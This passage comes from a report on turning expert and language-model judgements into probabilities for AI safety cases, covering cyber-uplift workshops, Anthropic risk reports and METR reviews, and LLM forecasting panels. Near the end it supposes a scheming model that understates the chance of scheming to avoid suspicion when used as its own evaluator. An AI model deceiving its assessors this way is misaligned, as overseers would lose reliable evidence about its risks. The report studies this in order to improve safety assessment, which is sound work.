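An error in the first part can make the overall risk look small even if the second part is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert puts the yearly risk at 0.2% without the capability and 1% with it, and thinks there is a 10% chance that models already have it. The overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.28%. If models do have the capability, the risk by the expert's own figures is 1%, more than three times as much. Experts should therefore revise their estimates as soon as new test results arrive. The institute's longitudinal panel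 on AI progress questions experts repeatedly, so it could show whether they update quickly enough.

### Whether the errors run in one direction

A risk assessment that adds up a list of possible failures will come out too low if the list is incomplete, unless overestimates of other items make up for the missing ones. Benjamin and colleagues find that the actual risks of the early Shuttle and of reactors were several times the calculated ones. They recommend adding a margin for dangers that analysts do not know about or underestimate.

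New systems probably need the largest margin. Of the 19 families of space launchers in the same paper's records, 15 flew at least five times. Across the first five launches of each of those 15, 21 of 75 failed (28%), compared with about 7% of all launches. These figures show how misleading a mature system's record would be as a guide to a new one, though they are not forecasts. Nobody has the accident record needed to choose a margin for frontier AI.

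Overall judgements can err in either direction. Jones reports that a NASA analysis during the Apollo programme put the chance of success below 5%, yet Apollo landed astronauts on the Moon and lost no crew in space. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the analyses. If the figure spurred engineers to make the spacecraft safer, as Jones suggests, it may have been reasonable at the time. The famous cases are also a biased sample, because investigators rarely revisit an estimate for a system that never failed.

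Motive may explain some of the Shuttle error. Feynman suggested that managers might have wanted to reassure the government to protect their funding, or might have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Neither explanation fits the AI forecasters, who had no product to defend but still gave low probabilities to what happened.

The dangerous error in an inability argument, the argument that a model is too weak to cause some harm, is to underestimate what the model can do. The tournament does not measure this error directly, because its participants predicted the abilities of future models, while a safety assessor has test results from an existing one. But an inability argument often includes a forecast, such as a prediction that nobody will get much more out of the model with better tools while it is in use. If the superforecasters' answers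 are read as confidence in four claims that AI would not reach these levels in time, that confidence averaged about 90%, and all four claims were false.

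## Human expert judgements of AI hazards

An inability argument usually relies on test results, such as which hacking exercises the model can solve. Someone still has to judge what a criminal could do with a model that gets those results. In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, asked cybersecurity experts to express that judgement in numbers.

### From hacking exercises to working malware

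Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises whose difficulty is measured by the time the fastest human team needed, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They picked five exercises, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

The experts imagined a criminal group that had used email to trick its way into a large company's systems. For each exercise, they estimated the probability that the group would create malware with a language model's help, if that exercise were the hardest one the model could solve. Murray and colleagues told them that professional forecasters had put the probability at 25% without a model.

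Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted, nine attended and seven stayed to the end. Murray and colleagues then dropped two of the seven, who had misread the question. Only five people's answers therefore remain for the three harder exercises. The experts worked in two groups and followed IDEA's steps at speed, with 15 minutes per exercise to read, estimate, discuss and revise. These are their final answers, in per cent:

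| Hardest exercise the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28, 28, 28, 29 | 25.5, 25.5, 30 | 28 |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35, 41, 45, 45 | 27, 28, 28 | 36 |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 32, 40, 45 | 30, 30 | 35 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 55, 60, 60 | 33, 33 | 48 |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70, 70, 75 | 38, 38 | 58 |

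Murray and colleagues summarise this as a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The five answers for the hardest exercise have a mean of 58%, but two people said 38% and three said 70% or more, so no individual answer falls within the 40–65% range.

The groups disagreed about what the exercises measure. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that an exercise is a well-defined, isolated problem, while real malware has to handle many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to get good results from a model.

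Discussion brought answers closer together within each group but widened the gap between the groups. On the fourth exercise, Group A's private answers ranged from 40% to 60% before the discussion and from 55% to 60% after it, while the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. Someone who saw only one group would have seen agreement and not known that the other group had reached a different answer. The groups may have differed from the start, since their private answers were already far apart on the second exercise. But each group had discussed the first exercise by then, and that discussion may have caused the gap.

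Suppose a model could solve the hardest exercise, and a safety case claimed that criminals using it would succeed at this step no more than 40% of the time. Two of the five experts would accept the claim and three would reject it. The mean shows neither this split nor the reason for it. That reason is the workshop's most useful result, because a developer could investigate whether success in such exercises carries over to real attacks.

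Some of the disagreement came from the wording. Participants asked what defences the company had, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the exercise every time or only once. Murray and colleagues later settled the last point by specifying that the model succeeds more than nine times out of ten.

### Fifty estimates for one kind of attack

The workshop covered a single step of an attack. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published models of nine whole attacks, from simple email fraud to state espionage. Each model calculates

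expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(success) × damage per successful attack.

P(success) is itself the product of the probabilities of the steps in the attack, each conditional on success in the step before. The researchers first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from historical data, and had a cybersecurity expert review the estimates. They then needed to know how a model of a given ability would change each factor.

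Human experts answered that question for only one of the nine attacks, in which a ransomware gang targets a small company. Language models supplied the estimates for the other eight. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert was asked for up to 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of ability. Every estimate required written reasons and the four numbers from IDEA's four-step question. The experts gave their estimates both before and after an online discussion led by superforecasters, so each could be asked for up to 400 numbers in total.

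To save work, the researchers did not ask about any factor whose probability was already 85% or more without AI. Such a factor has little room to grow, but omitting several can produce a large combined error. If AI raised three steps from 85% to certainty, a model that kept them at 85% would put the chance of success at only 61% of its true value.

#### Combining the nine experts

The researchers converted each expert's answers into probability distributions and ran many simulations. Each simulation picked one expert at random, with equal probability, drew a value for every factor from only that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values.

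When factors multiply, it matters whether the analyst keeps each expert's answers together. In an invented example, one expert gives each of an attack's five steps a 90% chance of success, and another gives each step 50%. Multiplying each expert's answers gives 59% and 3% for the whole attack, which average 31%. If the analyst instead averaged the experts at each step before multiplying, each step would get 70% and the whole attack 17%. The lower figure depends on a 70% chance at every step, which neither expert believes.

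#### What the panel found, and where it disagreed

The panel expected more damage with each harder exercise the model could solve, but was also less certain how much. The mean increase in damage was larger than at least three quarters of the simulated results, because a minority of very high values accounted for much of it. A decision based on the mean would therefore assume more added damage than a typical simulation produced.

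Experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the exercises got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities did not. This could reflect real uncertainty about advanced models, but probabilities cannot exceed 100%, and that limit alone would restrict how far apart those estimates could be.

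Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. The researchers suggest that some experts may be systematically too confident or not confident enough. However, the correlation measures attention to the consensus, which may be wrong.

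Two sets of answers looked odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure without AI, apparently because they had ignored that figure. Another gave the same answer for a factor at all five levels of ability, perhaps from fatigue or perhaps because they had concluded that AI would not affect that factor.

Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as which step of an attack benefits most from AI. They also hope that publishing specific numbers will let other experts say exactly where they disagree.

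### Narrow questions and broad ones

Murray and colleagues find that experts can answer narrow questions more easily than broad ones, because they have to keep fewer things in mind. "How likely is this gang to break into the network?" is a broad question, while a narrow one might ask about a single technique for breaking in. Narrow questions can also match a benchmark closely, since benchmarks tend to test narrow skills.

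Breaking a question into parts has drawbacks, though. An expert who knows how often gangs get into networks may have no idea how often each technique works. The analyst's list of techniques will also miss some that a broad answer would have included, much as participants in the fault-tree experiments neglected causes that were not listed. Two experts may also picture different attacks while answering the same narrow question, so their combined answers might describe an attack that could not happen.

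Errors in the narrow answers then multiply. If a panel sets each of ten factors 10% too high, the product is about 2.6 times the correct value. If the 10% errors are in random directions, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.35.

The workshop suggests that many errors would be systematic. The two groups differed because they disagreed about one thing, whether success on exercises carries over to real attacks, and this affects the estimates for nearly every step. On the hardest exercise, Group A's average was 1.9 times Group B's. If the groups differed by the same ratio at each of four steps, their estimates for the whole attack would differ by a factor of about 13.

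In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this problem. They point out that ten factors form 45 pairs, any of which may be related, but most current models assume the factors are independent. For example, a language model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating all 45 relationships would take more expert judgement, though, and the workshop's participants doubted that the extra detail was worthwhile when the data were so poor and it could give a "false sense of accuracy". Murray co-wrote the paper, so these doubts come partly from the people who built the models.

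For a safety case, a sensible compromise might be to ask a panel for both the overall probability of harm and the probability of each step leading to it, which would take only one extra question. If the overall estimate and the product of the step estimates differ by a factor of ten, someone has left out a route, counted a difficulty twice or failed to allow for the number of steps. The comparison would not show which estimate was right.

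### Who answers, and what they see first

Both panels were convenience samples, meaning people the researchers could reach who were willing to take part. About one in five of those approached for the ransomware study agreed. People who spend weeks on a study of AI-enabled crime may worry about it more than other experts do, or may have more time, and the studies cannot show which.

Jackson and colleagues report that an expert needs both deep knowledge of the hazard and an understanding of how AI is developing, and that few people have both. The field is small enough that one author of the Cybench study also took part in its workshop, and three other participants later became co-authors of the December paper. This overlap need not bias the answers, but it means the two studies provide less independent confirmation than they appear to.

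Generalist forecasters could fill some of the gap, but the participants in the 2026 workshop left open whether such forecasters can judge how much a particular AI skill helps with a particular step of an attack. The superforecasters in the tournament on existential risk predicted AI progress less accurately than domain experts did. That is a reason for caution, although predicting benchmark scores is a different task from judging their consequences.

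Murray and colleagues gave their experts simple calibration exercises as practice. They did not use such exercises to set weights, as Cooke's method would.

#### Possible anchors

Every expert in the Cybench workshop knew the 25% baseline before answering. On the first exercise, all seven final answers were between 25.5% and 30%. Anchoring would produce this clustering, but an answer near the baseline is also reasonable. One expert argued that models had already passed this level, and that a large effect would probably have been visible in the real world by then. Another moved from 75% to 30% after the discussion, and may have been correcting a mistake or conforming to the other experts' answers.

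The order of the exercises may also have affected the answers. Some participants told Murray and colleagues that seeing the exercises from easiest to hardest had inclined them to raise their answer each time. In the ransomware study, experts saw all the descriptions together, which Murray and colleagues suspect also encouraged steadily rising answers.

A model that can solve a hard exercise should also be able to solve easier ones, so the question almost requires answers to rise with difficulty. The rising trend is therefore weak evidence that experts can infer danger from a benchmark score. (Two members of Group A nevertheless gave lower answers for the third exercise than for the second. One explained that the third was more tedious than creative.) The size of the rise is a better indication of the experts' judgement, and the two groups agreed little on it.

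A benchmark can affect experts' answers in another way. In the ransomware study, estimates rose more steeply for factors tied to BountyBench, a set of real software flaws, than for those tied to Cybench. BountyBench may be more relevant to its factors, or the five exercises chosen from it may cover a wider range of difficulty. If the wider range explains the difference, the researchers' choice of exercises partly determined the panel's estimate.

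An experimenter could test for these effects by giving half the experts a different order or by showing them the baseline only after they answer. With panels of five to nine people, only a very large effect would show up.

### Checking the estimates

Murray and colleagues ran one small test of expert review. They sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities from a model of an attack without AI, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who notices only half of such errors would catch all three one time in eight. The reviewer could also draw on experience of attacks without AI, whereas nobody has comparable experience of attacks by criminals using an AI model that does not exist yet.

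Estimates of the harm from AI are much harder to check. Jackson and colleagues argue that only outcomes could validate a model of catastrophic risk, but the model is meant to prevent those outcomes. Even in cybersecurity, attackers rarely publish their failures, companies hide successful attacks, and incident records seldom note whether AI played a part.

They propose checking parts of a risk model instead. An uplift study measures how much an AI system helps with a task by comparing the success of people who use it with that of people who don't. Such a study could settle part of the argument between Groups A and B. Researchers would have to find volunteers with roughly the skills of a criminal gang and a realistic task that was safe to set. The result would apply only to the AI systems tested, and it would not show how many gangs would try.

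The workshop's participants saw expert panels partly as a substitute for better tests. Benchmarks measure what a model can do under controlled conditions, but estimating risk requires knowing what people will do with the model, which experts have to judge. Murray and colleagues had similarly concluded from the Cybench study that more exercises of the same kind would not help. On this view, disagreement in a panel can show which test to build next.

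Jackson and colleagues also suggest using the models to compare countermeasures, which requires less accuracy. Two models may give very different totals for yearly damage and still rank the same countermeasure as the most helpful. That result is useful to a developer choosing between safeguards, provided that the models do not contain the same error, but it does not show that the risk is below a fixed limit. An estimate of total risk based on a handful of modelled attacks would also leave out part of the danger, as the reactor estimates did.

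### "Low" and "unlikely" in risk reports

When developers assess their own models, they may state their confidence in words. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, as "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August. It accepted that the evidence in August could still plausibly support a rating of "very low". Readers cannot tell from the two ratings alone whether the estimated risk had risen by 10% or tenfold.

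The August assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is a structured argument. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment that occurs across a wide range of situations and that the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support this one: such misalignment is "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given experience with deliberately adversarial training, "somewhat unlikely" given the training of the current models, and "unlikely" given tests of those models. None of these claims includes a percentage.

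Without numbers, readers cannot easily tell how two grades of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely" combine to give "very unlikely". Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%. If an analyst treats the four lines of evidence as independent and multiplies the probabilities, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for diverse subclaims, the result is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 0.6%. If the four lines overlap completely, the result is 20%. Independence would be a strong assumption here, because a model that hides its aims well could mislead Anthropic in several of these ways at once.

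METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

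These two verdicts are compatible because, as in Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula, harm can be unlikely even if much of the argument for safety is wrong. A single figure for the risk would not have shown this distinction or the reason for METR's agreement. Readers need that reason to judge when to stop relying on the verdict, since a more capable model would remove most of the basis for it.

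The wording still doesn't give a decision-maker a number. "Low" might mean one chance in 100 or one in 10,000, so two reviewers could both choose the word and disagree by a factor of 100. An IDEA panel would at least have exposed such a disagreement. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

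METR had much more access when it later reviewed a different risk, that AI would greatly speed up research and development. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had concluded that the February report on the same subject did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In each case, the reviewers' opinion of the evidence was more informative than the grade.

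European rules do not yet specify how to produce expert judgements of AI hazards. According to Jackson and colleagues, developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate systemic risks and to model how they could arise. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and researchers have not agreed on what they are. So a developer cannot look up how many experts to ask, how to combine their answers, or how much disagreement is too much.

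## Language models in place of the expert panel

A study like the one on ransomware can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, and Murray and colleagues found that this covers only one kind of attack. Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in place of the nine experts, which took 11 minutes and cost $11. At that price, a developer could ask a panel like this about every claim in a safety case and ask again whenever the evidence changed.

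### Fifty instances of one model

Barrett and colleagues built a panel from 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They gave the instances 40 roles, such as macroeconomist, policy analyst and futurist. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1.5, which is high, to get varied answers.

Each instance gave a probability. If the standard deviation of the 50 answers was 10 percentage points or more, each instance received the others' answers and gave a new one, for up to five rounds. The final figure was a weighted average that gave more weight to instances whose answers had varied least between rounds.

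Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All the questions were from after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters because its probabilities were less extreme.

That result does not show which forecasts were more accurate, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing which events will happen. The panel also differed most from Metaculus on political and organisational developments, and the offline-within-a-day claim is about a development of that kind.

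### Repeatable figures for eight defeaters

The panel then estimated how likely it was that each of eight defeaters in the cyber safety case template would hold. Barrett and colleagues ran the procedure ten times and reported the mean and standard deviation of the results:

| Defeater | Probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% ± 4 |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% ± 6 |
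| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% ± 5 |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% ± 5 |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% ± 6 |
| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | 66% ± 4 |
| Developers cannot see how others enhance the model | 62% ± 7 |
| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% ± 5 |

If the defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them held would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues used the figures mainly to decide which defeaters to tackle first, because they expected developers to deal with most of them before relying on such an argument.

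They took the small variation between runs as a sign that the method was objective and reproducible, but it shows only that the same model gives similar answers to the same prompts. A temperature near zero would have made the answers almost identical without making them any more accurate.

The variation is also larger than one would expect from 50 independent opinions. If 50 independent answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, their simple average should vary by only about 1.4 points from run to run. The observed variation was 4 to 7 points. Unequal weights could explain some of this, and so could feedback, if it drew the members of each panel towards a slightly different figure.

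Most of these figures also can't be checked against outcomes. The claim that "cyber risks may outpace monitoring" is almost certainly true if "may" means that it is possible. To score the 71%, someone would have to specify which risks, which monitoring and by what date.

#### Weighting by steadiness

Barrett and colleagues gave more weight to instances whose answers changed less, whether or not those answers were right, whereas Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers. Their formula divides by the variation in each expert's answers. In the invented panel on the offline claim, Expert E, who moved from 20% to 60%, would get an eighth of the weight of Expert A, who moved from 95% to 90%. Two other experts never changed their answers, so the formula, taken literally, would give them infinite weight.

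In people, steadiness can be a sign of knowledge. The RAND students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate, presumably because some of them knew the answer. Fifty instances of one model have the same knowledge, so differences in steadiness come from their roles and from chance.

### Forecasting since 2024

Newer systems forecast far better than GPT-4o-mini. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, and chance could easily explain the smaller gap. People still took the top four individual places.

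ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives similar results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system built around web search that matched superforecasters on the benchmark, which the paper calls relatively easy. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system had also overtaken them for the first time on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events.

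Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the systems are being compared with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has a stake in the answer, but the institute gives the same caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Early results can also fail to hold. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

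The best language model systems are now probably close to the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Many of these systems look up recent news and combine several models, while a panel working from a fixed briefing does neither. Matching superforecasters may not help much with AI hazards, since the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress.

### Predicting benchmark scores

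A safety case often needs a quantity that nobody will observe, such as an attacker's chance of success under stated assumptions. Lorenz and Fritz therefore tested their panels on a similar quantity with a known answer. Three hacking benchmarks have published success rates for AI agents (language models equipped to use tools). The panel saw the results and descriptions of all the agents except one and estimated the missing score. On BountyBench, which covers ten agents and three types of task, the missing score was one agent's result on one type.

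Each panel consisted of five personas, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, all played by one model. The table gives results for GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, in that order, with errors in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores | Mean error | Error from averaging the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
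| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. A negative correlation is expected when guesses are based only on the other scores, because removing a high score lowers the average of the rest. On BountyBench, the correlation within each type of task fell from 0.71 to 0.30.

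Most of the accuracy came from the agents' names. In one answer, a panellist reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than two Claude models on the list and stronger than OpenAI's o3-mini, and placed it between them. This skill would help with a claim about how a new model will score on a familiar test. There is no such list for the offline claim, because nobody has ranked companies by how quickly they withdrew a dangerous model.

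The largest miscalibration on CyberGym came when the missing agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Safety assessors face that situation whenever a developer releases its most capable model yet.

The panels' ranges also contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as confidence intervals, because the panellists gave a "plausible" range with no confidence level, so no hit rate would have been the correct one. Asking the panellists how confident they were in their ranges, as IDEA does, would have made the ranges testable.

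This test used a single round of answers with no feedback, so it is evidence for averaging several answers from a model, but not for the discussion that defines a Delphi method.

### Comparisons with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also reran three studies of human experts. In the Cybench workshop, the two groups' answers had differed by 17 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of the group that gave the higher answers, and Opus 4.1's answers were higher still. Murray and colleagues, by contrast, found that their panel of Claude personas agreed closely with only one of the two groups. Their later paper describes its estimates as closer to those of the more conservative experts, so language models have disagreed much as the experts did and have not settled which group is right.

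In the ransomware study, both of Lorenz and Fritz's panels stayed close to the human medians on probabilities but not on quantities. For the most capable AI system, the median human estimate was 30 criminal groups attempting such attacks, up from 10 without AI. GPT-5.1's median was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175. Both models listed the same limits on growth, including law enforcement and a saturated market, so their written reasons do not explain the gap.

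Murray and colleagues had put the same questions to five personas of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk calculated from its estimates was sometimes less than a tenth of the experts' figure. If the experts' figures are right, two models from one developer therefore erred in opposite directions. Different prompts may explain some of the difference.

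In the third study, the ice-sheet panel, both models gave a median of about 65 mm of sea-level rise for 2050 under high warming, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. The two models' estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6.

#### An ambiguous ransom

One gap between the human and model estimates in the ransomware study came from the wording of the question. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those payments average $550,000. The task was to estimate the mean ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five panellists in each model's panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, which was a defensible reading of the question.

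When Lorenz and Fritz asked specifically for the ransom among victims who pay, every panellist's estimate for the least capable AI system was within 6% of $550,000. A developer could use a model panel this way to find unclear questions before experts spend weeks answering them.

The episode also shows how discussion can lead a panellist to abandon a correct answer. One Opus 4.1 panellist had used the intended reading and answered $575,000. After the summary reported a mean of $254,000 and mentioned one notably higher estimate, the panellist cut its answer to $275,000, reasoning that it was an outlier. The GPT-5.1 panellist in the same position kept its answer and suggested that the others had interpreted the question differently.

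The $165,000 figure appeared only in the Opus panel's reasoning traces, which the model produces before its answer, and not in the panel's written reasons. A safety case that records only a panel's stated reasons may therefore omit the assumption that determined the panel's estimate.

### Why passing both tests is not enough

Lorenz and Fritz propose two conditions that any reliable panel must meet. It must be accurate and well calibrated on checkable questions similar to the real one, and its estimates must move in the right direction when someone adds relevant evidence.

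The first condition is necessary only if the checkable questions need the same skill as the real question. Someone who understands how executives behave in a crisis might fail to predict hacking scores and still be the best judge of the offline claim.

Their own results show that the two conditions are not sufficient. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 both met them, with almost equal errors on the benchmarks, yet their estimates of the number of criminal groups were 27 and 175. At least one of those figures must be badly wrong. Their estimates of the number of attempts per group also differed by a factor of 2.9, so these two quantities alone would make their estimates of total damage differ by a factor of about 19.

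Sensitivity to evidence has a similar weakness, because an estimate can move in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Lorenz and Fritz gave the GPT-5.1 ice-sheet panel observations made after 2018, which showed that each ice sheet had added only 0.1 or 0.2 mm more than the earlier trend implied. The panel's median for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that a fall of that size was justified. In a safety case, the size of the change may decide whether a claim passes its threshold.

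### Whether personas count as separate experts

Averaging reduces error only to the extent that the panellists make different errors. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, then n panellists are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, chosen here for illustration, five panellists are worth 1.19 independent experts and 50 are worth 1.24.

Nobody has measured this correlation for safety claims, but the personas seem to add little variety. In the first round of the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that estimates from different personas of one model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points. After feedback, these gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points. On the Cybench workshop questions, replacing all five specialists with identical "superforecasters" changed the estimates by an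 average of 3 points or less.

Five personas of one model are closer to one expert who answers five times than to a panel of five. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using first-round spread and disagreement between models as signs of uncertainty, because feedback narrows the final spread. Barrett and colleagues found some support for this in their Metaculus test, where answers tended to be wrong on questions with more spread among the instances, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

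Using models from several developers should help, but the models learn from much of the same text and may share its mistakes. A larger panel can also do worse if the new members are weaker. In the summer 2026 tournament, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, while a team of the ten best trailed by 0.26.

### What a model may already have read

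A model can appear to predict a result that it actually remembers. Lorenz and Fritz checked for this on Cybench, whose first results predate both models' knowledge cutoffs. When the models tried to recall results without seeing the other agents' scores, their errors were 19 and 13 points, compared with under 5 for the panels. On agents whose results appeared after the cutoffs, the panels' errors rose only to 5.3 and 6.7 points. Memorised scores therefore explain little of the panels' accuracy.

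Memorisation is harder to rule out when models are compared with published human judgements. The ice-sheet study appeared in 2019, so both models may have learned its answers. A model trained today could also have been trained on the ransomware experts' figures, in which case its agreement with them would prove nothing. Telling the model to ignore the figures would not solve this. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites research showing that models instructed to forget later events do not behave like models that were never trained on them.

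### Models judging models

The panel of GPT-4o-mini instances rated seven defeaters between 62% and 73%, and the one about models scheming at 19%. The low figure could be a sensible judgement of AI systems at the time. It could also reflect the model's training data, which ends in October 2023, or training that led it to describe AI models as safe. Ten more runs would not show which explanation is right, because the low figure would recur under all three.

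When a developer uses its own model as the panel, the same training may have shaped both the model and the system it assesses. If the developer overlooked a kind of failure, the model may miss it too.

A more capable model could deceive deliberately. As an invented example, suppose that a trustworthy model would give scheming a low probability 90% of the time, and that a scheming model would do so 95% of the time to avoid suspicion. By Bayes' rule, a low answer would then be very slight evidence of scheming. A high answer would deserve investigation, because the model has little reason to make one up.

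Using models from other developers would reduce the conflict of interest, though they may have learned similar opinions about AI. A more direct check would be to repeat the planted-error experiment with the panel, using evidence of scheming as the flaw and varying whether the system in the argument has the panel's own name, a rival's or an invented one. If the panel's estimate barely changes with the evidence, or falls when the system shares its name, the panel should not judge that claim.

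## Whether a confidence figure for an unprecedented AI hazard has meaning

A panel of experts or a language model can supply a confidence figure for almost any claim, including one about a hazard that has never occurred. Some people think such a figure always has meaning, because it expresses an opinion. Others would trust it only from someone who has passed a test, and still others think it has little value for new hazards, whoever supplies it.

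### A probability as the price of a bet

In the 1920s and 1930s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti separately explained probability in terms of betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the developer in the cyber example takes its AI system offline within a day. An assessor who is 80% confident should be willing to buy the ticket for anything up to 80 cents and sell it for anything more. On this subjectivist view, an event can have a probability even if nothing like it has happened before.

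An assessor's probabilities must fit together, which philosophers call coherence. Imagine two tickets, one that pays $1 if the developer acts in time and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If an assessor would pay 80 cents for the first and 30 cents for the second, someone could sell the assessor both for $1.10. Only one ticket would pay out, so the assessor would lose 10 cents whatever happened.

Bloomfield and Rushby take the subjectivist view of confidence in safety claims. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends giving probabilities to events that do not repeat, such as a landing on Mars before 2050.

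The view is attractive for safety decisions because deploying a system is a bet. Suppose that releasing a model gains $10 million if the safety claim is true and costs $1 billion if it is false. Release pays off on average only if the claim has a probability above about 99%. A developer who releases the model without stating a probability is still acting as if the claim were that likely.

Avoiding numbers can also cause confusion. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

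But a coherent figure can still be uninformative. An assessor who gives the developer an 80% chance of acting in time and a 20% chance of failing is coherent, and so is a colleague who reverses the two figures. Someone who knows nothing about a list of unrelated questions and answers 50% to each is also coherent. Betting also works badly for claims that nobody can settle, such as "this evaluation represents real use", unless the parties first agree on what would count as representative.

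### Whether passing a test is enough

Cooke would trust only experts who do well on calibration questions. Most experts in the professional studies were poorly calibrated, which supports testing them in some way. The main doubt is whether performance on calibration questions carries over to a new hazard.

Rae and Alexander describe a dispute between Cooke and his critics Bolger and Rowe. Bolger and Rowe argued that good scores mostly show skill at expressing uncertainty, so someone who knows little about a subject but is well calibrated could outscore an overconfident specialist. Cooke replied that the scores are meant to measure calibration, and that there is no reason to think good calibration would not carry over.

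Calibration questions can give a developer good reason to discard an assessor's confidence figure for a new hazard, but probably a much weaker reason to rely on one. An assessor who is badly overconfident about how long emergency drills take is unlikely to do better on real emergencies, which are harder to predict, and even one who predicts drills well may be wrong about real emergencies.

### Experts who understand the mechanism

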